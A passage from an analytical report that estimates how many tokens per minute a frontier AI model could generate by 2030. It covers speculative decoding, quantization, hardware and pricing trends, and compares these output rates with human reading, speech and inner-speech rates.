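expected tokens = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With five proposals and an acceptance rate of 80%, the average is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41, or 3.36 tokens. The first position always produces a token, because the program replaces a rejected proposal with another token. The second produces one only if the program accepted the first proposal, which happens 80% of the time, and so on. The original method by Leviathan and colleagues adds an extra token whenever the program accepts every proposal, which raises the average to 3.69.

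The gain in speed is smaller, because writing the draft takes time. If the draft model needs a fraction c of the large model's time per run, then:

speedup = expected tokens ÷ (1 + γ × c)

| Proposed tokens | Expected tokens per round | Speedup, c = 24% | Speedup, c = 10% | Speedup, c = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 2.95 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 3.36 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
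| 8 | 4.16 | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| 16 | 4.86 | 1.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

The 24% column uses Erdil's maximum speeds for Llama 3 70B and its draft model, Llama 3 8B. The 8B model has about a ninth as many parameters but still takes about a quarter as long per token, because communication delays slow small models too. At that ratio, the best possible speedup is about 1.5 times, and proposing 16 tokens at a time gains nothing.

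Erdil's detailed model gives similar results at 80% acceptance. In the recommended setups, speculative decoding raises the speed of Llama 3 70B from 69 to 95 tokens per second, or 38%, at almost the same cost per token. The paper's text gives the gain as 66%, so the figure probably depends on which point of the cost curve one compares. Llama 3.1 405B speeds up from 35 to 71 tokens per second, at a 12% higher cost per token. The larger model gains more because drafting takes a smaller share of its time.

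Current speculative decoding methods appear to do better. Epoch AI estimates that they triple decode throughput at a fixed batch size. Because they don't speed up prefill, the gain in total throughput is only 1.6 to 2 times. In Nvidia's MLPerf entries, the system predicts and checks up to three additional tokens at a time.

The acceptance rate limits how much further speculative decoding can speed up generation. Even with an instant draft model, the average could not exceed five tokens per round at an 80% acceptance rate, or ten at 90%. Erdil found rates from 70 to 90% for pairs of Llama models, depending on the prompt. Predictable text such as boilerplate code should therefore gain more speed than difficult reasoning.

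Faster hardware for the draft model would also help. If a Groq rack generated drafts at 3,400 tokens per second, each proposed token would take 0.3 milliseconds. Ten proposals at 80% acceptance would then make a large model that takes 10 milliseconds per run 3.4 times as fast, ignoring the time needed to send drafts between racks.

### Fewer bits, fewer active weights and smaller caches

Quantization means storing numbers with fewer bits. It reduces the amount of data the machine has to read and, on chips that support the format, speeds up arithmetic as well. By the cube-root rule, halving the size of the weights should raise the maximum speed by 26%. Erdil's detailed model gives about the same gain for Llama 3 70B in its recommended setups:

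| Weight format | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 83 | $0.70 | 13 |
| 8-bit | 99 | $0.37 | 7 |
| 4-bit | 122 | $0.23 | 4 |

Reducing a model's numerical precision from 16 bits to 4 raises speed by 47% and cuts the cost per token by two thirds. The gain can be larger when the compressed model fits on one GPU or server instead of several.

Little of the gain from using fewer bits per weight remains to be made by 2030. Epoch AI's estimates already assume 4-bit weights for Kimi, and Nvidia says its own 4-bit format does not reduce output quality. Going from 4 bits to 2 would add perhaps another 20 to 25% to speed, if developers could do it without making the model worse. After that, the number of bits could be halved at most once more, to 1.

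Sparser models could generate text faster. Kimi needs only about 3% of the arithmetic of a dense model of the same size, and it reads only about 16 gigabytes of active weights when processing a single request. In large batches, however, sparsity still reduces the arithmetic but barely reduces the amount of weight data the hardware must read.

Smaller KV caches help most in long contexts. If every attention head (one of the parallel parts of the attention mechanism) has its own cache, a GPU using 16-bit numbers does only one operation per byte of cache it reads. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so it would use less than 1% of its arithmetic speed. Sharing a cache among 12 heads, as Mistral Large 2 does, raises this to about 4%. Erdil estimates that around 100 heads would have to share a cache to remove the bottleneck this way.

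Kimi and DeepSeek-V3 compress the cache instead. They store a short summary of each token's results and calculate attention directly on the summaries. At 100,000 tokens of context, Kimi's cache is 3.5 gigabytes, about a tenth the size of Mistral's, partly because Kimi's cache uses 8-bit numbers.

### Diffusion language models

Diffusion language models start with a block of blank or random tokens and improve the whole block over several passes, instead of writing one token after another. A model that finishes 256 tokens in 32 passes averages eight tokens per pass, more than speculative decoding yields at typical acceptance rates.

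The first commercial versions generated roughly 1,000 to 1,500 tokens per second. Google DeepMind reported 1,479 tokens per second, excluding a 0.84-second start-up delay, for Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model from May 2025. The same year, the startup Inception reported 1,109 tokens per second on H100s for its small programming model, Mercury Coder Mini. Its reasoning model Mercury 2, released in early 2026, ran at about 1,000 tokens per second on Blackwell GPUs.

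These diffusion models were close in quality to small ordinary models, though not on every task. Gemini Diffusion scored 89.6% on a basic programming test, compared with 90.2% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. On a test of graduate-level science questions, it scored 40% to Flash-Lite's 57%. Inception likewise compared Mercury 2 with other companies' small, fast models. These speeds therefore don't show how fast a diffusion model of frontier size and quality would be.

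Diffusion also requires more arithmetic. The model in the example above processes 256 positions in each of 32 passes, so it does 32 times as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model of the same size. A chip serving a single user has spare computing capacity, so the method can still be very fast. On a machine serving many users, the extra work would reduce total output. Using fewer passes reduces the extra arithmetic but gives the model fewer chances to correct mistakes.

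### Which gains multiply?

The speedups from speculative decoding and faster hardware multiply. Speculative decoding reduces the number of times the large model runs, while shorter delays and faster memory reduce the time each run takes. If each doubled the speed, together they would quadruple it, as long as the draft model sped up too. The gains from quantization and higher memory bandwidth also multiply, but a twofold improvement in either raises speed by only about 26%. On chips that hold the model in on-chip memory, reading from memory takes a smaller share of the time, so quantization mainly reduces the number of chips needed.

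Large batches, speculative decoding, compressed caches and diffusion all use arithmetic capacity that decode leaves idle, so each leaves less for the others. Chunked prefill, in which the machine processes new prompts in small pieces while it generates answers to earlier ones, uses the same capacity. This spare capacity shrinks as users are added. Epoch AI's formulas imply that a GB200 rack running Kimi with 8,000-token prompts and chunked prefill keeps its arithmetic units busy 16% of the time with 100 users, 56% with 400 and 95% with 800.

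Adding speculative decoding to the same formulas lowers the best batch size. With five proposals and 3.36 tokens per round, the machine does about 1.5 times as much decode arithmetic per token kept but reads the weights and caches less than a third as often. The arithmetic units are then fully busy at around 160 users instead of 870. Peak output falls by about 14%, while each stream becomes 4.6 times as fast. These numbers assume ideal hardware without delays, but they suggest that speculative decoding lets an operator serve fewer users much faster with little loss of total output.

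Speculative decoding also loses some of the benefit of sparse models. When DeepSeek-V3 serves a single request, it reads 3% of its experts to process one token. If each token picks its experts at random, checking four proposed tokens could require reading up to 12% of the experts, and checking eight could require up to 22%. Neighboring tokens may share experts, which would reduce the extra reading. In large batches, speculative decoding adds little reading because the machine reads nearly all the experts anyway.

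### What slows models down

Model growth can cancel any of these gains. By the square-root rule for dense models, a model needs to grow by only the square of a speed gain to cancel it:

| Change | Gain in speed | Growth in parameters that cancels it |
|---|---|---|
| One GPU generation at fixed cost | 1.25 times | 1.6 times |
| Blackwell to Rubin, memory bandwidth alone | 1.36–1.40 times | 1.8–2.0 times |
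| 16-bit to 4-bit weights | 1.47 times | 2.2 times |
| Attention and feedforward in parallel | 1.54 times | 2.4 times |
| Speculative decoding, Llama 3.1 405B | 2.0 times | 4.1 times |
| Adding Groq chips, best case | 5 times | 25 times |

If a developer enlarges a model only by adding layers, however, a 25% increase cancels the speed gain from a new GPU generation. If the developer widens the layers instead, the parameter count can nearly double before the gain disappears. Adding experts to a mixture-of-experts model slows generation even less, especially in small batches, because each token uses no more experts than before.

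Contexts are growing as well. Nvidia says that an agent's context can grow to hundreds of thousands of tokens, compared with 1,000 to 8,000 in typical chat. For one request to Kimi, a context of 100,000 tokens adds 22% to the data the machine reads for each new token. At about 460,000 tokens, reading the cache takes as long as reading the active weights. In a batch of 100 requests, lengthening the context from 8,000 to 100,000 tokens increases reading time by about 60%, more than the gain from Rubin's memory bandwidth in short contexts.

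## How many tokens per minute could one copy generate in 2030?

In 2030, one copy of a frontier model will probably generate between 1,800 and 24,000 tokens per minute at its default speed, and between 18,000 and 300,000 in the fastest tier. The middle estimates are 7,200 tokens per minute (120 per second) at the default speed and 90,000 (1,500 per second) in the fastest tier. These estimates are original to this report and are based on trends in measured speeds, a calculation from the hardware, and the likely choices of the companies that sell the models.

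### Extending default speeds

The simplest projection takes two measurements of default speed and assumes that growth continues at the same annual rate:

speed in 2030 = speed in 2026 × (speed in 2026 ÷ starting speed)^(4 ÷ years between measurements)

GPT-4 generated 8.2 tokens per second in April 2023, and GPT-6 Astra generated about 50 in October 2026. That is a sixfold increase in three and a half years, or a factor of about 1.7 per year. Four more years at this rate would give about 390 tokens per second in October 2030, or roughly 24,000 per minute.

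Other pairs of measurements give very different answers. The last two columns of this table are new calculations:

| Starting point | End point | Growth per year | Tokens per second, October 2030 | Tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo at launch, late 2023: 50 | Astra, October 2026: 50 | none | 50 | 3,000 |
| GPT-3, autumn 2022: 33 | Astra, October 2026: 50 | 1.1-fold | 75 | 4,500 |
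| GPT-4, April 2023: 8.2 | Astra before its speed increase: 30 | 1.4-fold | 130 | 7,900 |
| GPT-4 Turbo after it slowed, early 2024: 20 | Astra, October 2026: 50 | 1.4-fold | 190 | 11,000 |
| GPT-4, April 2023: 8.2 | Astra, October 2026: 50 | 1.7-fold | 390 | 24,000 |

The date in the fourth row is approximate.

GPT-4 is a poor starting point because it was unusually slow. GPT-3 had run about four times as fast half a year earlier, so part of the growth since April 2023 is a return to earlier speeds. GPT-4 Turbo's launch speed is also a poor starting point, because it was unusually fast while few customers were using the model.

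The end point matters even more, because the final measurement sets the level from which growth continues and also affects the growth rate. Someone who made the GPT-4 projection just before OpenAI sped up Astra in October 2026 would have forecast 130 tokens per second instead of 390.

### Extending the fastest tier

The same method gives an absurd result for the fastest tier. Speed grew 91-fold, or nearly fourfold a year, from GPT-4's 8.2 tokens per second to the 750 that OpenAI advertised for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. If that growth continued, a model would generate more than 250,000 tokens per second by the end of 2030, or over 15 million per minute.

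Most of the 91-fold increase came from comparing a standard tier with a premium one. Sol's Standard tier was only 6.6 times as fast as GPT-4. The remaining factor of 14 came from moving the same model to Cerebras chips and serving it to a small group of customers. A company can make that move only once, so to continue the trend it would have to find another change of the same size every two years.

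Physical limits also rule it out. At 250,000 tokens per second, each token takes 4 microseconds. In Erdil's account, Llama 3 70B makes 320 stops in every run, and a single hop at each stop takes at least 320 microseconds in total. The model would have to produce 80 tokens per run, while speculative decoding yields three to five.

A fairer comparison uses premium services at both ends. Groq's lead over Nvidia-based services in 2024 implies about 300 to 450 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B. Sol's 750 tokens per second, about two years later, implies that speed grew 1.3- to 1.6-fold a year. If that growth continued, speed would reach about 2,300 to 5,600 tokens per second by the end of 2030. This trend is only a rough guide because the models and chips differ, and Sol is probably larger than Llama 3 70B.

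### Projecting from hardware and model size

The formula for the minimum time per token gives a projection that doesn't depend on past speeds. The maximum speed of one copy on GPUs is the number of tokens kept per run divided by the time per run.

The middle case uses these assumptions:

- Each GPU reads 32 terabytes per second. This is what Rubin's 20 would become after two years of growth at 26% a year, the rate from 2016 to 2022. Many machines in use in 2030 will be about two years old.
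- Each hop takes one microsecond, as in Erdil's simple formula.
- The model reads one trillion parameters per run, at half a byte each. With layers growing as the fourth root of the parameter count, it has about 155 layers.
- Speculative decoding yields three tokens per run after allowing for the time spent on drafting.

One GPU would need 15.6 milliseconds to read the weights. The 155 layers have about 620 stops, so one hop at each stop adds 0.62 milliseconds per run. According to the formula, a run takes the least time, 4.2 milliseconds, on about nine GPUs. At three tokens per run, one copy would generate about 710 tokens per second, or 43,000 per minute.

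As a check, the formula gives about 400 tokens per second for the same model on Blackwell GPUs. OpenAI advertises 300 for Astra Ultrafast, so the formula is roughly right, though Astra's size is not public.

The slow and fast cases change each assumption in turn. The last column shows the result when only that assumption changes:

| Assumption | Slow case | Middle case | Fast case | Tokens per second if only this changes |
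|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory bandwidth per GPU | 20 TB/s | 32 TB/s | 50 TB/s | 580–870 |
| Delay per hop | 2 µs | 1 µs | 0.5 µs | 480–1,060 |
| Parameters read per run | 10 trillion | 1 trillion | 100 billion | 200–2,900 |
| Tokens kept per run | 1.5 | 3 | 5 | 360–1,180 |
| All four together (tokens per second) | 54 | 710 | 8,500 | |

Model size changes the result most, by a factor of nearly 15, mainly because it is the least certain assumption. The upper value comes from *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about very rapid AI progress. Dean expects frontier models equivalent to 10 trillion dense parameters by early 2027. The lower value could describe a small model trained to imitate a larger one, or a mixture-of-experts model serving so few users that it reads only a small part of its weights.

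The inputs rank differently when each changes by the same factor. Doubling the tokens kept per run doubles the speed. Halving either the delay per hop or the model's size raises it by about 50%, and doubling memory bandwidth raises it by only 36%. A forecaster trying to narrow the range would therefore gain most from evidence about model sizes, and then from evidence about how many drafted tokens large models accept. Better estimates of memory bandwidth would help much less.

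The four assumptions are unlikely to all turn out slow or all turn out fast. Treating their effects as independent errors on a logarithmic scale gives a range of about 160 to 3,400 tokens per second.

The formula leaves out the fixed start-up delays in Erdil's detailed model of H100s. Over 620 stops, they would add 6.7 milliseconds and cut the middle case from 710 to about 270 tokens per second. Future systems will reach the speeds in the table only if engineers remove most of these delays.

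Memory bandwidth limits speed much less on chips that keep the weights in on-chip memory, because reading them takes almost no time. Dean puts the bandwidth of Cerebras's current wafer at 21,000 terabytes per second and expects 34,000 from a 2027 version. Reading 500 gigabytes of weights would take 24 microseconds on the first and 15 on the second. Sol generates 750 tokens per second, or one every 1,333 microseconds. If its weights take up about 500 gigabytes, the faster memory would save less than 1% of that time. Further speed gains on such chips have to come from shorter delays, fewer layers or more tokens per run.

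### Full machines and default speeds

Default tiers run well below the maximum speed because operators serve many users at once on each machine. Astra's default speed is a sixth of its Ultrafast maximum. If that ratio holds in 2030, the middle case gives a default of about 120 tokens per second (7,200 per minute), and the range of 160 to 3,400 tokens per second becomes roughly 30 to 570 tokens per second.

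Better chips won't necessarily raise default speeds. On a machine serving as many users as it can hold, each copy's speed without speculative decoding equals the memory bandwidth divided by the memory capacity. By Dean's figures, this is 42 tokens per second for the B200 but only about 25 for the Rubin Ultra designs then expected in 2027 and 2028.

Erdil's figure is slightly higher, at 25% more speed per GPU generation. If Astra's successors were no harder to run, two or three more generations at that rate would raise the default speed from Astra's 50 tokens per second to between 78 and 98. The hardware evidence therefore suggests a default of roughly 100 tokens per second, well below the 390 implied by the trend from GPT-4.

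### How fast are prices falling?

If the cost of running a model falls quickly, its operator could use the savings to serve fewer users per machine, each at a higher speed. The size of the savings depends on what one measures.

The price of reaching a fixed score on a benchmark has fallen 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of Epoch AI research. They tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks over time. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for 0.04 cents, 725 times less. The full report, *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), traces the 13-fold rate back to 2023.

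The price of a given level of performance falls more slowly as that level gets older. Roodman and Bye find that it falls 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. In that case, some of the early fall in price comes from shrinking profits, which doesn't free any computing capacity for speed.

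Epoch AI had earlier estimated a much wider range from data to early 2025, with prices falling 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the level of performance. The price of matching GPT-4's score on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The fastest declines were also the most recent, and Epoch AI warned that they might not last.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a slower price decline of 5- to 10-fold a year. They multiplied each model's prices by the number of tokens it used on a benchmark, whereas Epoch AI's earlier estimate compared prices per token. The difference matters for reasoning models, which can be cheap per token but write far more tokens. They then restricted the data to open-weight models, where competition should keep profits low, and removed the effect of falling hardware prices. They attributed the remaining decline, about threefold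 a year, to better algorithms.

Studies of the whole market find still slower price declines. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the quality-adjusted price falls about 70% a year, or 3.3-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) estimates a fall of about 40% a year, or 1.7-fold, between January 2025 and July 2026, with an uncertainty range from 1.1- to 2.4-fold. Zhu's index covers posted prices across the market, including models that a customer looking for the best deal would ignore. The index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026, and the data do not establish that the price per completed task fell.

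Small differences in the annual rate become enormous over four years. This table applies each rate to a piece of work that costs $50 in late 2026:

| Estimate | Fall per year | Cost in late 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | $0.002 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | $0.005–$0.08 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.3-fold | $0.41 |
| Zhu | 1.7-fold | $6.50 |

The first two rows apply to someone who always switches to the cheapest model that can do the job. They probably overstate the fall in prices over four years, since Roodman and Bye themselves find that it slows. Zhu's rate is closer to the average change in quality-adjusted list prices.

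### Where the savings go

So far, companies have spent most of the savings on stronger models. At three input tokens per output token, the price of OpenAI's flagship fell only 2.3-fold in nearly four years, from $37.50 per million tokens for GPT-4 in March 2023 to $16 for GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. But in Epoch AI's data, the price of matching GPT-4's science score fell more than 300-fold in 21 months, from $37.50 to $0.12. The cheapest model to match it at the end of that period was Phi 4, a small model from Microsoft.

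The number of cheap models has also grown. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price fell from about $30 per million tokens in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026, but that prices changed very differently for flagship, mid-range and economy models. Customers therefore get lower prices mainly by using smaller models. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a benchmark stayed flat or rose, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

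Customers reward companies that release better models instead of speeding up old ones. Zhang and colleagues followed sales on OpenRouter, where switching models is easy. A frontier model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period, and newer models from other companies took four fifths of the lost share. Price competition explained almost none of the decline. A company that used its savings to speed up an old model would probably lose most of these customers. However, OpenRouter's users are unusually willing to switch, and large companies with long contracts may move more slowly.

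How quickly a frontier model's share of use falls also depends on the task. The share halved in about nine weeks for programming and in seven months for role-play, but did not decline for translation. Companies have more reason to compete on speed and price where existing models are already good enough.

Rising demand also favors total throughput over the speed of each stream. Weekly token sales through OpenRouter grew from 12 billion in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026, or about 35-fold a year. One marketplace can grow much faster than the industry. Worldwide capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. But as long as customers are waiting for capacity, an operator earns more by filling its machines than by running them below capacity to make each stream faster.

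Cheaper tokens do not automatically lead customers to buy faster ones. In Erdil's model, a tenfold price cut at every speed does not change which speed buyers choose, because the ranking of the options stays the same. Buyers choose faster output only if it becomes cheaper relative to slow output, for example because of shorter delays between chips.

A buyer who puts a fixed value on an hour, by contrast, would buy more speed as tokens became cheaper. If all token prices fell tenfold, an hour saved with GPT-5.6 Sol's Fast mode would cost about 60 cents instead of $6, and many more people would pay for it. Programmers waiting for an agent are more likely to value time this way than a company processing a million documents overnight. Premium tiers should therefore grow, even if default speeds change little.

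Better algorithms could also let a model of a given ability run much faster. If the threefold annual gain measured by Gundlach and colleagues came entirely from needing fewer parameters, speed would rise 1.7-fold a year under the square-root rule, or ninefold in four years. A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could then write about 450 tokens per second by default in 2030 and 2,700 in a premium tier. These figures are optimistic, because some of the measured gain comes from models using fewer tokens. Such a model would also be well behind the frontier by then, and the customers who now use Astra might prefer a slower, stronger one.

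### Published forecasts

Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was 2,500 tokens per minute at the highest total throughput, with 62,500 possible if an operator gave up throughput for speed. Dean forecasts speeds only for 2027, for the models that a leading AI company would run internally to automate its research:

| Quarter of 2027 | Tokens per second | Tokens per minute | Parameters (dense equivalent) | Copies |
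|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 230 | 13,800 | 10 trillion | 300,000 |
| Second | 290 | 17,400 | 10 trillion | 400,000 |
| Third | 360 | 21,600 | 5 trillion | 500,000 |
| Fourth | 430 | 25,800 | 2 trillion | 600,000 |

These speeds are a compromise between two extremes that Dean calculates for 1,000 specialized chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes per second of bandwidth. At one extreme, each chip holds its own copy of the weights and serves 440 requests. It reads 16 terabytes per step, so each request gets 45 tokens per second. At the other extreme, ten chips share one copy of the weights and serve only ten requests. They read 5.3 terabytes per step at ten times the bandwidth, so each request gets 1,350 tokens per second.

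The higher figure assumes that communication between the ten chips takes no time. In Dean's 250-layer model, the chips would stop to communicate about 1,000 times per run, or four times per layer. With one microsecond per hop, Erdil's simple formula adds 4.3 milliseconds to the reading time of 0.74 milliseconds, which cuts the speed from 1,350 to about 200 tokens per second. Dean does not count speculative decoding, which would raise the speed to about 590 tokens per second if each run produced three tokens.

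This objection affects Dean's averages less because they lie between the extremes, but they rest on other strong assumptions. They assume that the company designs its own inference chip and has thousands of them by early 2027. Later speed increases come partly from AI systems that improve algorithms so quickly that the best model shrinks from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion within a year. The forecast's summary is also more optimistic than its table, with a million copies each writing 500 words (roughly 670 tokens) per second.

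Astra's Ultrafast tier already runs at up to 300 tokens per second, above Dean's figure for early 2027, although Astra may be smaller than the model in the forecast. Its default speed, 50 tokens per second, is far below Dean's figure. This gap is consistent with Dean's view that a company automating its own research would want more speed than ordinary customers buy. Dean also expects such a company to favor speed slightly more in 2028, as extra copies become less useful and new hardware becomes available.

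### Ranges for 2030

A single range for all tiers would be too wide to be useful, because the two kinds of service respond to different pressures. The ranges below are judgments that should hold in about four cases out of five:

| Tier in 2030 | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, tokens per second | 30 | 120 | 400 |
| Default, tokens per minute | 1,800 | 7,200 | 24,000 |
| Premium, tokens per second | 300 | 1,500 | 5,000 |
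| Premium, tokens per minute | 18,000 | 90,000 | 300,000 |

The low default is the speed at which GPT-5.5 and Astra ran for part of 2026. Defaults could stay there if companies put all their gains into larger models and more users, but they are unlikely to fall much lower, since customers find slower output hard to use. The high default matches the trend from GPT-4 and would require companies to change their priorities. The middle default is slightly above what GPU improvements alone would give, because more tokens per run and smaller active parts of models should also help.

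For the premium tier, the low value equals Astra Ultrafast's current maximum and would apply if much larger models canceled the gains from better hardware. The middle value is twice Sol's current maximum and about twice the middle result for GPUs, since the fastest services will probably keep using chips with on-chip memory. At 5,000 tokens per second and three tokens per run, each run can take 0.6 milliseconds. A model with 620 stops would then have about one microsecond per stop, including the arithmetic. Going much faster would require a shallower model or a method such as diffusion that produces many more tokens per run.

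## How do tokens per minute compare with human thinking?

At the middle estimate for 2030, one copy in the fastest tier would write 180 times as many tokens per minute as Steinhardt's figure for a thinking person. That multiple depends heavily on how one measures the human rate. Published rates for human language and thought range from about 210 to 5,600 tokens per minute, and using the highest would reduce the multiple to 16.

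### Where the figure of 500 comes from

Steinhardt compared five human rates, taking those for reading, speaking and listening from the psychologists Rayner and Clifton. Skilled readers read 250 to 350 words per minute, and people normally speak at 120 to 200. Listeners can follow speech at twice its normal speed or more, which Steinhardt put at about 400 words per minute. The other two rates come from Korba's study of inner speech, the silent talking that accompanies some thinking. People thought in fragments at 380 words per minute, but a minute of those fragments would take about 4,200 words to write out in full.

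Steinhardt chose 380 because most of the five rates lie between 300 and 400. At four tokens to every three words, this comes to 507 tokens per minute, which he rounded to 500. The last three columns show how many times faster a model is than each human rate:

| Human activity | Words per minute | Tokens per minute | GPT-6 Astra, default | GPT-6 Astra, Ultrafast | Premium tier in 2030, middle estimate |
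|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking | 160 | 210 | 14 | 84 | 420 |
| Reading | 300 | 400 | 7.5 | 45 | 225 |
| Inner speech, condensed | 380 | 500 | 6 | 36 | 180 |
| Listening to fast speech | 400 | 530 | 5.6 | 34 | 170 |
| Inner speech, written out in full | 4,200 | 5,600 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 16 |

If we take human thinking speed to be 4,200 words per minute instead of 380, every multiple of human speed is divided by 11. Astra's default speed falls from 6 times human speed to about half of it. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 falls from 5 times human speed to 0.45 times, and his estimate for a single sped-up copy falls from 125 times to 11 times.

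Reading and listening take in text, so they are more comparable to prefill, the stage when a model processes its prompt, than to generation. Models' lead over people is much larger in prefill. In Epoch AI's tests, a recent OpenAI model started answering a prompt of about 50,000 tokens after roughly 1.3 seconds. A person reading 300 words per minute would need about two hours to read it.

The conversion from words to tokens adds a smaller error. Steinhardt suspected that 1.5 or even 2 tokens per word would be more realistic than 1.33, which would raise the human baseline to 570 or 760 tokens per minute.

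### What Korba measured

Korba's study first appeared in 1990, as "The Rate of Inner Speech" in *Perceptual and Motor Skills*, though Steinhardt dates it to 2016. According to Lœvenbruck's *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*, participants solved short verbal problems in their heads and reported the clipped inner speech they had used for each one. They then expanded it into a full statement of how they had solved the problem. Korba counted the words in both versions.

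At Korba's rates, someone who solves a problem in six seconds uses 38 words of inner speech and needs 420 words to explain the solution. The figure of 4,200 words per minute is the number of words needed to explain a minute of thought, not the speed at which anyone in the study talked to themselves.

Both counts depend on what people remember and report. Participants who have to give a full account may add steps that became clear to them only as they explained, which would make 4,200 too high.

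Inner speech in complete sentences is much slower. In *The rate of expanded inner speech during spontaneous sentence productions* (Netsell, Kleinsasser and Daniel, 2016), 20 adults timed themselves saying the first thing that came to mind, both silently and aloud. They were only slightly faster when speaking silently. Brock's thesis *The Rate of Inner Speech* (2008), which used a similar design, found no significant difference on average, and some people were faster aloud. Experiments in which people recited set material have also had mixed results. *A Cognitive Neuroscience View of Inner Language* (Lœvenbruck, Grandchamp and colleagues, 2018) reports that several found silent recitation faster, while three found the two rates similar.

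A person who reasons silently in full sentences probably produces little more than 210 tokens per minute, less than half of Steinhardt's baseline. People reach 380 words per minute by leaving words out.

The fairest rate for comparison depends on how a model uses its tokens. If its hidden reasoning spells out every step, 4,200 words per minute is the closer match, because the text resembles the full statements that Korba's participants gave afterwards. Steinhardt similarly noted that models are verbose, so each of their words conveys less than a person's. But he also pointed out that models write while they think, and some of what they write, such as computer code, would take a person much longer to produce. For finished text, 380 words per minute greatly overstates human speed.

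Much human thinking also involves no words, so a count of words per minute leaves it out. Some studies interrupt people with a beeper at random moments and then interview them about what was in their minds. Lœvenbruck reports that inner speech appears in about 26% of these samples on average, though the share for individuals ranges from almost none to nearly all. The other samples contain images, feelings, sensations, and thoughts that people can describe precisely but did not experience in words or pictures.

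### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, avoid counting words by measuring human behavior in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. They estimate that people operate at about 10 bits per second in a wide range of activities. One of their examples is an advanced typist who copies a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or two words per second:

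2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

The same method works for tasks that don't involve language. A Rubik's cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so memorizing one arrangement means taking in about 65 bits. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before solving it blindfolded, a rate of 11.8 bits per second. Memorizing a shuffled deck of cards reached 17.7 bits per second, and playing StarCraft, a video game, at a professional level takes about 10.

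The figure of 10 bits per second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister's table ranges from 5 for memorizing binary digits to between 30 and 50 for recognizing objects. It gives 28 to 45 for reading English and 39 for speech in a study of 17 languages. But their own calculation for English speech at 160 words per minute gives only 13.

At 50 tokens per second, the typist's formula gives a model about 190 bits per second, 19 times the human figure. This adds little to a comparison of words per minute, since the formula multiplies both speeds by the same number of bits per word. But unlike tokens per minute, bits per second doesn't rise when a tokenizer cuts the same text into smaller pieces.

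The measure works less well for hard thinking, because it doesn't reflect how much thought went into an answer. As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds* (2026), a paper on brain-computer interfaces, explains, the rate includes only differences that change the outcome of a task. In typing, for example, it includes which key is pressed but not how hard. By this rule, a model that spends two minutes writing 6,000 hidden tokens before answering yes or no has produced at most one bit, the same as a doctor who takes two minutes over the same decision.

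Critics have mostly objected to what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates, according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants and so has an interest in high estimates, calculated one such rate at about 465 bits per second, which is enough to describe 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions, 10 times a second.

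That calculation treats every position as independent and equally likely. Zheng and Meister reject the same shortcut for typing because counting the keys on the keyboard would greatly overstate the information in each keystroke. An arm's position now largely predicts its position a tenth of a second later, so the true rate must be well below 465, though it could still be above 10. The conscious rate is the relevant one for comparisons with a model that only writes text anyway. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who did not take part in the study, described it to Scientific American as "roughly the pace of casual typing or conversation".

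### Is token speed thinking speed?

Erdil objected to such comparisons when GPT-4 was the leading model. A program can produce random tokens very fast, and each improvement in their quality requires more computation per token. By raw speed, a small, weak model will therefore look like a faster thinker than a large, capable one. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, but Erdil considered it the faster thinker on any difficult task. He argued that anyone who ranks systems by raw speed should also say that a pocket calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

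Erdil accepted that AI systems can think faster than people, but he disputed the much larger claim that they do so millions of times faster, which people often support by comparing chip clock speeds with the firing rates of neurons. He preferred to compare computation, using an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second. By that measure, a single stream of tokens can look slow. Kimi K2.6 has 32 billion active parameters, so at 50 tokens per second it does about 3.2 × 10¹² operations per second, around a three-hundredth of the estimate for the brain.

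Others replied that this number describes the brain's internal activity, and that comparing output is more useful because a more efficient process might reach the same answers with far fewer operations. They proposed timing people and models only on tasks that both can complete, with most weight on the hardest of those tasks. On this basis, one participant judged the models of the time to be 10 to 100 times as fast as people and much cheaper. Another calculated that 50 tokens per second is about 18,000 lines of code per hour, easily 100 times what a developer writes, but conceded that the models could produce little beyond routine code.

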